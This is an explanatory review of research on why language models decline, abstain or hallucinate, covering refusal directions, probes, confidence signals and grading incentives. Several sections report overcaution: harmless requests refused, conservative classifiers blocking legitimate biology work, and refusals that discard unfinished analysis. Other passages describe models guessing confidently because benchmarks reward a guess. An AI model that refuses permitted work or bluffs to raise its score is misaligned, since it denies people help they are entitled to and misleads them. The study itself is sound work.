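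Even in Son and colleagues' data, the overlap is uneven. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate harmful requests from their harmless versions. The same probe separated missing-knowledge requests from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on missing knowledge separated harmful requests from harmless ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

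The decision to decline may form first, with the reason for it determined only in the model's last layers. In one model's final layer, the difference between the directions for safety refusals and admissions of ignorance favored words like "legal" and "privacy" on the safety side and "based" and "presently" on the knowledge side.

Other experiments also suggest that the directions differ more in how they affect the reason a model gives than in how they affect whether it declines. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding any of several refusal directions made models decline more often, even on harmless prompts. The kind of reply varied with the direction, from citing a policy to asking for missing context.

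In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra. When they added an abstention direction, the model called it a trick question and claimed that neither man had children. When they added a safety direction, it declined on the grounds that the request was sexually suggestive. They also found that changing a model's tendency to abstain can affect its safety behaviour, so developers should test both after changing either.

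These results fit the view that safety refusals and admissions of ignorance rely on largely separate signals for why to decline but share some of the machinery for declining. They don't support treating the two as one decision. The size of the shared part is uncertain, and nobody has measured it in the leading commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

### One threshold for two problems

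A shared tendency to decline doesn't help a model choose which questions to decline. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) shows this for two knowledge problems: giving a wrong answer to a good question, and answering a question that has no valid answer. The paper criticizes the common method of using one confidence score, with one threshold, for both problems. Wagner did not test safety refusals.

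The main test used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions contained a false premise. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters were about as confident when answering these questions as when answering sound ones. Using that confidence to detect false premises gave an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 for four of them and 0.43, worse than guessing, for the fifth.

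Wagner then instructed two of the models to point out false assumptions, using 120 questions of each kind.

| Model | Instruction | Challenged false premises | Challenged sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Point out false assumptions | 74% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Point out false assumptions | 76% | 78% |

The instruction made both models much more willing to object, but Qwen objected slightly more often to sound questions than to questions with false premises. Llama objected to one sound question by claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Both models are small, and newer ones may check premises better.

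### Refusing harmless requests

Safety refusals can be misplaced too. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to answer. Researchers call this over-refusal, and XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025) are two of the earlier benchmarks for it.

Over-refusal is hard to count because some refusals don't include phrases like "I can't help with that." The raters for *Refuse without Refusal* also counted a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but left out the main information, or if it dwelt on risks instead of addressing the request.

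*Refuse without Refusal* attributes false refusals of harmless requests partly to training examples. A typical refusal example contains a stock sentence declining the request, followed by an explanation. The paper found that the stock sentences led models to rely on superficial cues when separating harmful from harmless requests. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a similar level.

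In some recent products, a system separate from the model blocks requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests for dangerous biology and cybersecurity, among other things. The model itself showed "very low rates of over-refusal" in Anthropic's tests on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. But the company describes the classifiers as "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. In such a product, a classifier can make the safety refusals while the model decides when to admit ignorance.

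Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Blocked requests usually fell back to a less capable Claude model. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If the new version still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model.

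### How refusals changed Claude Fable's scores

The testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares the resulting scores with scores that count every refusal as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) makes the same comparison for the next version, which had both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

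| Model and test | Fallback answers accepted | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |

Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond when the scoring changed from including answers from Opus 4.8 to counting blocked questions as wrong. Neither score measures Fable's scientific knowledge.

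The two scores give a minimum for Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered. The 37.6-point gap between them consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so Fable answered at most 62.4% of the test. It got 55.56% of the whole test right, which means that at least 89% of its answers were correct. Without fallback, a user would have received a correct answer only 55.56% of the time.

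On SRE Bench, 195 of Fable 5.1's 262 tasks involved a fallback to another model. The published percentages imply that Fable completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 where the other model helped (16%). The blocked tasks may have been harder, so this gap doesn't prove that the help made results worse. But the combined score of 22.9% is a poor estimate of what either Fable or its fallback can do alone.

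A test of abstention could have the opposite problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. If it had scored the blocked questions as "not attempted" instead of accepting the fallback answers, Fable's hallucination rate would have been lower if Fable would have got any of them wrong. The model would have appeared better at admitting ignorance, even though a classifier had stopped it from answering. Recording safety refusals as a separate outcome would avoid both problems.

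Even then, a refusal rate applies only to the setup in which it was measured. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 in 10,552 runs across its benchmarks when the model was released in September 2026. On one therapeutics benchmark, the model answered only seven of 100 tasks. On another biology benchmark, it refused 49.3% of the time when software called Pi connected it to its tools, and 16.8% of the time when Claude Code did.

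The model refused some apparently low-risk work, such as assessing how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug, but never refused questions about zebrafish or other model organisms. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. It had typically run four commands by then, so the user lost unfinished work as well as the answer.

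## Whether models can tell hard questions from easy ones

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some signal that separates the questions it will get wrong from those it will get right. Researchers have looked for this signal in models' activations, in models' stated confidence, and in how much models' answers vary between attempts at the same question.

Most students might fail an olympiad problem that a model solves nine times out of ten. If the model slips on the tenth attempt, its answer is wrong even though the problem is easy for it. A signal could track how hard the problem is for people, how hard it is for the model, or whether this particular answer is correct.

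A model that declined every question people find hard would decline some that it nearly always answers correctly. Model difficulty, meaning how often the model fails a question over repeated attempts, is a better basis for deciding when to decline, and researchers can try to estimate it before the model writes anything. But if a model fails a question one time in ten, researchers can't use that rate to identify which answer is wrong.

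Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of half its questions correctly and a 10% chance for each of the others. Scoring each question by its exact success rate would separate the model's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The score can't separate correct from wrong answers to the same question, because those differ by chance from one attempt to the next. Separating them takes a signal from the answer itself.

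Questions that are harder for people also tend to be harder for models, as with the Dutch word puzzles, so it is easy to mistake a signal of one kind of difficulty for a signal of the other.

### How to train and test a probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes for model difficulty in five steps:

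1. The model attempts each question several times, and the researchers record the share of attempts it gets right.
2. They run the question through the model again, stop before the reply begins, and save the activations at every layer for the last few tokens. These tokens mark the end of the user's message, so the model has processed the whole question by then.
3. They find the weights that best predict the recorded shares from the activations.
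4. They repeat this for every layer, token position and several settings of a penalty on large weights, and keep the combination that works best on a fifth of the training questions, which they had set aside.
5. They test the chosen probe once, on new questions.

In the third step, the researchers look for the weights *w* that minimize

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

where hᵢ is the list of activations for question *i*, yᵢ is the share of attempts the model got right, and α is the strength of the penalty. The model itself doesn't change.

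A probe must be tested on new questions because it has so many weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 8,192 activations per token at each layer. With 500 training questions and no penalty on large weights, a probe could match almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.

Lugoloobi and colleagues score these probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the questions in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. When the label is just whether the model succeeded, they use AUROC.

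A probe can score well on new questions by detecting their topic, so a high score doesn't show that the model represents difficulty. If competition problems that mention logarithms are usually harder than those that mention apples, a program that only counts words could also score well. Researchers therefore need to compare the probe with a baseline that uses the same labels and the same test but receives only the words of the question.

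Lugoloobi and colleagues used TF-IDF as their baseline. It scores each word by how often it appears in the question and gives less weight to words that are common across the questions. Only the probe's improvement over this baseline can be attributed to what the model computed from the text.

### Two Oxford studies

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) studied 60 models with up to 72 billion parameters. It measured how hard math problems are for people using results from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a set of contests for secondary school students. A statistical method called item response theory converts the students' results into a difficulty score for each problem. The best probe's ranking of the problems had a correlation of 0.88 with these scores. On programming problems from the site Codeforces, the best correlation was 0.81.

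Even for models with about half a billion parameters, the probes scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the AMC problems, although these models presumably solve few of them. Perhaps a model can represent a problem's difficulty without being able to solve it, but the probes may also have been detecting topics and phrasing. Lugoloobi and Russell had no baseline that used only the words of the problems, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They also chose the best layer and position for each model using the same questions they scored it on, which probably makes the figures slightly too high.

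The best correlation with difficulty for language models was only 0.58. However, those difficulty labels recorded how other language models had done on a different set of questions, grade-school arithmetic problems, so the lower figure could be due to the questions, the labels or both.

The study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, which came out in February 2026, removed most of these problems. It used about 4,000 AMC problems with both human difficulty scores and the probed model's own success rates. These are the rank correlations for two Qwen mathematics models and for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort:

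| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model difficulty, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model difficulty, words only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Words alone account for much of the probe's high correlation with human difficulty. The probe improves on them by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for model difficulty. So the activations seem to add roughly as much information about the model's own failures as about human difficulty, even though the correlations for human difficulty are much higher.

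The model-difficulty signal weakened as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, with the correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the signal harder to extract. But the word-only baseline also fell, and the probe's lead over it barely changed, which suggests that the success rates themselves became harder to predict.

This might have ordinary causes. A model that solves nearly every question has few failures to rank. The researchers also ran GPT-OSS only five times per question, compared with 50 for the Qwen models, so its measured success rate could take only six values. And a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for chance to affect the result after the probe has made its prediction.

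When the task was to predict whether the majority of five answers would be correct, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. A small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.76 at high effort, so in that test much of the signal was still there in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. But the neural network was much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates.

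Simple baselines occasionally predicted success better than the probe did. On programming problems, words alone scored 0.83 for a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.81 for the probe. For a general-purpose Qwen model answering mathematics questions once each, question length scored 0.73 and the probe scored 0.68.

Still, at every level of reasoning effort, probes trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than the students' results did. GPT-OSS also wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain is a poor sign that the model will fail.

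A developer can use the signal even if the model doesn't. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict the chance of success, then weighed it against cost to send each question to one of five model settings. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort at about 70% lower cost. A system could also use the prediction to decide when to search or abstain, although a probe trained on mathematics might not work on other subjects.

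### Predicting failure from another model's activations

A probe may beat the word-only baseline only because it has a better representation of the question. To test whether a model's activations contain information about its own chances of success that other models' activations lack, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, also predicted each model's success from other models' activations. For example, they used Llama's activations on a question to predict whether Qwen would answer it correctly.

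One study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full sets, another model's activations usually worked about as well as those of the model being tested.

That could happen even if each model had private information, because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A signal that Llama will fail is therefore also a fairly good signal that Qwen will.

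Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had a consistent advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

This makes sense if the part of the signal unique to each model comes from memory. Qwen's activations can't show whether Llama learned a particular actor's birthplace, because that depends on Llama's training data. But the difficulty of an equation can be read from the activations of any model that represents the equation well. The Oxford probes, which used mathematics and programming problems, may therefore predict a particular model's failures without detecting any information that only that model has.

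### Recalling a fact and getting it right

If the private signal comes from memory, it may show only that the model is recalling something, true or false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mostly reveal this kind of recall.

For example, a model may complete the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training data. The same association gives a correct answer when the sentence is about where he studied or worked. For an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, the model has no strong association, so an answer such as "Portland" is closer to a blind guess.

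To separate these errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, the researchers called the error a false association. Otherwise they called it unassociated, which is roughly a guess.

Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 sentences, giving 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 false associations and 7,381 guesses. The researchers then tested several signals on their ability to separate correct answers from each type of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama and a Mistral model of similar size:

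| Signal | Llama: guesses | Llama: false associations | Mistral: guesses | Mistral: false associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The answer's probability, the subject's popularity and the probe all detect guesses well. Only the probe detects false associations better than chance, and only moderately.

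A test that mixes the two types of error can hide this weakness. Only 16% of Llama's errors were false associations, so a probe could miss many of them and still look like a good detector of falsehood. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views and found that false associations made up about 1% of the errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. A warning system built on these signals would therefore be least dependable on well-known people and places, where users may be least inclined to check.

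The same difference appeared when the researchers trained Llama to decline questions. After training on guesses, it declined 82% of new questions that led it to guess, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on false associations, it declined only 33% of new questions that triggered them.

The division between the two types of error is somewhat arbitrary, because some correct answers also fall below the average used as the cutoff. An AUROC of 0.69 is also consistent with some information about truth. The evidence comes from short factual sentences and two small models. Reasoning models may behave differently because they can check an answer before giving it.

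### Evidence for a truth signal

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that a model's activations at the words of its answer contain information about whether the answer is true. A classifier trained on these activations detected errors better than existing methods. But the classifiers carried over only between tasks that required similar skills, which is evidence against a universal truth signal.

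The choice of test data may explain part of the disagreement. Servedio et al. (2025) point out that many earlier studies used artificial true and false statements, which may be easier to separate than the plausible errors a model produces.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report that a truth signal in a model's activations can help identify correct answers, though the finding has important limits. They took 50 questions with known answers and subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. They used the resulting direction to choose among answers to new multiple-choice questions. Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they reported that this improved accuracy on factual tests by up to 32 points over choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions,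 the reported gain was 38 to 52 points.

These gains are weaker evidence for a general truth signal than their size suggests. On one factual test, the answer the model rated most probable was right only 35% to 44% of the time for the three smallest models, so the baseline was easy to beat. When used to judge single answers as right or wrong, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability. In two of three models, the directions from different tests were nearly unrelated, and a direction from factual questions didn't work on TruthfulQA. That failure may reflect wording as well as truth, since a correct answer on TruthfulQA often denies a popular belief.

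### Changing the difficulty signal

A probe can extract information that the model never uses. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and observing whether the model behaves differently.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, November 2026) defined a problem's difficulty as the length of the reasoning that Qwen3.5-4B wrote for it, and trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict that length. The predicted and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 in the four models they probed, though surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation in the probes' scores.

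They then shifted Qwen's activations at one layer by two standard deviations along the difficulty direction. The probes' scores in later layers moved as expected, but the length of the model's reasoning didn't change.

This result is evidence against a simple internal control over the model's effort, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses difficulty in some other way. Ishraq and colleagues tried one layer, one direction and one strength on 60 problems, while their probe needed 20 to 50 directions to capture difficulty well. A larger change, or one that covered all those directions, might have had an effect.

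Two earlier experiments did change behaviour, but neither clearly shows that difficulty was the cause. Lugoloobi and Russell pushed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model toward "easy", which made its answers shorter and more accurate. Without the push, the model often failed to finish an answer, in one case repeating a single word until it ran out of space. The push may have improved the answers only by preventing this malfunction.

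In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They found that some heads in Qwen2.5-7B responded to easy problems and others to hard ones, then strengthened one group and weakened the other. When they made problems register as harder, the model's output became 3% to 15% shorter, which they interpret as giving up early.

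In a later test on the same model, making problems register as easier also shortened the output, by 108 tokens on average. In Llama, making them register as harder lengthened it by 267. The controls are also a problem, because changing randomly chosen heads in Qwen lowered the difficulty score by 0.370, more than the 0.135 drop from changing the heads that were supposed to carry the signal. The supposed difficulty heads affect how much a model writes, but the results don't establish that they do so by representing difficulty.

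A difficulty signal can also predict different things on different sets of problems. Ishraq and colleagues used theirs to predict whether a model's correct answer would survive small changes to the problem. On a sample of 34 results from competition problems, predicting that answers to easier problems were more likely to survive gave an AUROC of 0.88. On another collection of mathematics problems, the same rule gave 0.35, meaning that answers to harder problems were more likely to survive. The researchers attribute most of the reversal to one type of change, which was more common among the easy problems in the second collection.

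### Stated confidence

Users of commercial models can't inspect activations, but they can ask a model how sure it is. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models could often predict whether their own answers were right. In one method, the model first proposed an answer. The researchers then gave it the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the reply "True" as a confidence score.

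*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported that models' confidence scores were accurate on multiple-choice tests, but that models had trouble calibrating their confidence on difficult questions. The title became a common summary of the field, though the models tested are now several generations old.

Some of the best evidence on recent leading models comes from their decisions to abstain, which are a crude measure of confidence. GPT-6 Sol's abstentions were a good signal of difficulty on the satellite questions, but in the Arctic test the models' abstentions were, on average, barely better than chance. A model may be much better at judging whether it will answer correctly when it has something to check, such as the number of clear satellite images.

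### Disagreement among repeated answers

Researchers can also look for likely errors without asking the model how confident it is. They ask it the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and treat disagreement as a warning. For example, DeepSeek-V3's answers clearly disagreed when it gave three different birthdays for the same person.

This method fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, asked a system with retrieval which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search returned information about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and the model answered "Ramesses II" in all five attempts.

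Across six sets of questions, Julka measured how often a system's five answers to a question agreed when they were wrong. In a system that searched a network of linked facts, all five agreed in 42% of the errors. In one that searched ordinary text passages, the figure was 59%. If each system were wrong on 30 of every 100 questions, a user who trusted only unanimous answers would still accept about 13 wrong ones from the first system and 18 from the second.

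More attempts won't help much if each one starts from the same misleading page. A separate check of whether the retrieved passages supported the answer caught many of these errors, and it was the only check that raised a warning in the Osireion case. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with disagreement between attempts, so the two measures can complement each other.

Julka also tried accepting an answer only if the repeated answers, the passages and the search results all looked reliable. This raised accuracy among the accepted answers from 69.7% to 91.9%, but the system accepted only 7.7% of all answers. That might suit a hospital that sends the remaining questions to a person, but few other users would tolerate so few answers.

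Some unanimous errors come from a false association in the model's memory rather than from retrieval, and others may be correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong. Julka therefore treats the 42% and 59% as upper limits on the share of errors caused by a search that repeatedly returns the wrong material or none.

### Telling ambiguity from ignorance

Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question can also be harmless. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might answer "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half, and be right every time. If asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, it might alternate between the actors from the 1967 and 2016 films because the question doesn't specify which film. But if it alternates between two guesses at an obscure person's birthday, at least one of them is wrong.

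Each answer has a probability of one half, so a confidence score based on probability or agreement is the same in all three cases. But the model should answer the question about the war, give both actors or ask which film the user means, and admit that it doesn't know the birthday. If a question has N equally good answers and the model splits its probability equally among them, each gets 1/N, so the model appears less confident when there are more good answers.

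Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Why Don't You Know?* They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing a key detail, such as "When was that building constructed?" People checked each question.

Three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered all the questions. The researchers then withheld the answers with the lowest confidence first and measured how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improved. For questions with a missing detail, only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as correct.

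| Questions in the test | Signals that worked best |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | Agreement combined with token probabilities |
| Several acceptable answers | Often token probabilities |
| One correct answer, mixed with questions missing a detail | Stated confidence, especially for the two larger models |
| All three types | Often agreement among repeated answers |

No method of scoring confidence was best throughout. The scores tracked answer quality best when each question had one correct answer and the main problem was a lack of knowledge. A developer who tested a confidence score only on clear factual questions could therefore expect it to do worse with real users.

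Stated confidence was the best method for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in the tests with missing details, and second best for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that the method improves with model size, but the three models came from different companies, so they differed in more than size. The questions may also be unusually easy to recognize as incomplete, since a phrase like "that building" clearly refers to something the user hasn't identified. A question about *Casino Royale* is harder to recognize as ambiguous because it looks complete to anyone who knows of only one film.

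*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even a combination of several scores could not separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. Adding a classifier that estimated whether each question was ambiguous improved error prediction across the models and datasets in the study. It helped on clear questions too, probably because a low score is easier to interpret when ambiguity is unlikely to be the cause.

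The classifier's estimates often worked as well as the correct labels, or better. This is encouraging because a product has no labels for its users' questions. But the product still needs a classifier that can recognize ambiguous questions, and the older models Su and Cardie tested did this poorly when asked directly.

A more direct method, which Tang and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, is to clarify the question and see whether the uncertainty disappears. The system, called ICE, writes several clarified versions of a question, gets the model's answers to each and combines them. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

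total uncertainty = average uncertainty after clarification + disagreement between the clarified versions

The first part comes from missing knowledge and the second from ambiguity. Measured in bits, an even split between two answers is 1 bit of uncertainty, and a single consistent answer is 0. Suppose there are two equally likely clarifications for the question about the snake, one for each film, and that rewording the question about the birthday makes no difference:

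| Question and model | Total | After clarification | Due to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, model knows both actors | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Birthday, model alternates between two guesses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Snake, model names Scarlett Johansson for both films | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method correctly separates ambiguity from ignorance in the first two rows, where a single confidence score would be the same for both. In the last row, the model has learned only the actor from the 2016 film and gives her name whichever film the question specifies. Both measures are therefore zero, although the question is just as ambiguous as before, and a user who meant the 1967 film gets a confident wrong answer.

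## Why models answer when they have reason not to

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem leaves out the earlier rate. The last 20 minutes cost $4, and the cost of the first 16 is impossible to work out. Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, often writes early in its reasoning that the first rate is missing, then assumes one and gives an exact price.

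Failures like this have three main explanations. The model may have no internal signal that separates questions it should answer from those it shouldn't. It may have such a signal, but its threshold for answering may be so low that the signal rarely changes the reply. Or it may misread the question and confidently answer a different one.

| Explanation | What activations and reasoning should show | What should happen when a developer encourages abstention |
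|---|---|---|
| No signal | No difference between the two kinds of question | Abstention rises equally on both |
| Low threshold | A clear difference, even when the model answers | Correct abstention rises much more than over-abstention |
| Misreading | Confident reasoning about a different question | Little change, unless the model rereads the question |

Each explanation could be right about some failures. For example, a model might have no signal that it never learned a person's birthday, but a good signal that a price is missing.

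The rate of over-abstention helps to distinguish the explanations, because raising the threshold for answering usually adds unnecessary abstentions as well as correct ones if nothing else changes. More correct abstentions without more unnecessary ones are better evidence that the model has improved at telling which questions it should answer.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

The best-known theory comes from Kalai and colleagues, who begin with the base model. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains only valid statements, so the model can't pick up errors by copying them.

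Next, they imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. The task is to label each one valid or invalid. A language model can take this test if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

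The error rate is how often the model generates a false statement. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that scores above the cut-off and the share of real text that does.

The bound holds because both kinds of labelling mistake lead to false output. The model labels an error as valid when it gives that error a probability above the cut-off, so it will sometimes generate the error. If it labels real text as invalid, that text scores below the cut-off, and a calibrated model must put an equal share of its output below the cut-off too. Valid statements in that share can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so errors make up the rest.

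Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, slightly below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date scores above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

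The bound is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because otherwise the model could predict text better by scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down together. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because real text looks nothing like its output. The theory therefore applies to base models, but not necessarily to finished products. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

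### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The singleton rate is an estimate, originally due to Alan Turing, of how often the next example will be entirely new. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of further examples will probably concern people the sample never mentioned, and the model has to guess their birthdays. The singleton rate doesn't imply that the model forgets whatever it saw once.

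The exact bound subtracts δ and two corrections, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model answering birthday questions with a 20% singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proved an earlier version that left out prompts and "I don't know" replies.

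This part of the theory explains guesses about obscure facts but not how models handle ambiguous questions. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They note that their definition of an error, which depends only on the prompt and the response, doesn't cover this case.

### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this, because a correct answer scores one point while "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention.

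Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64, despite giving 36 wrong answers. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

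This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but much weaker evidence of how strongly it shapes the models people use. In AbstentionBench's comparison of training stages, rewards for checkable answers lowered abstention recall by only one or two points. Some evaluations also penalize errors now. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, mentions that Anthropic used a net score like AA-Omniscience's.

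### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the prompt. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is higher than the target.

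For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. One that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 points and should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues' paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

The imaginary model from the section on scoring shows how the penalty changes the best policy. It gave 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 were right, and 55 with 60% confidence, of which 22 were right.

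| Target and penalty | Score if it gives all 115 answers | Score if it gives only the 60 more confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0, no penalty | 70 | 48 |
| t = 0.5, penalty 1 | 25 | 36 |
| t = 0.75, penalty 3 | −65 | 12 |

One objection is that the penalty changes the threshold for answering without making the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model ranks its answers in the same order in every row, and 12 of its 60 more confident answers are still wrong. If it had the same 61% confidence in every answer, it would do best under a three-point penalty by abstaining on every question and scoring zero.

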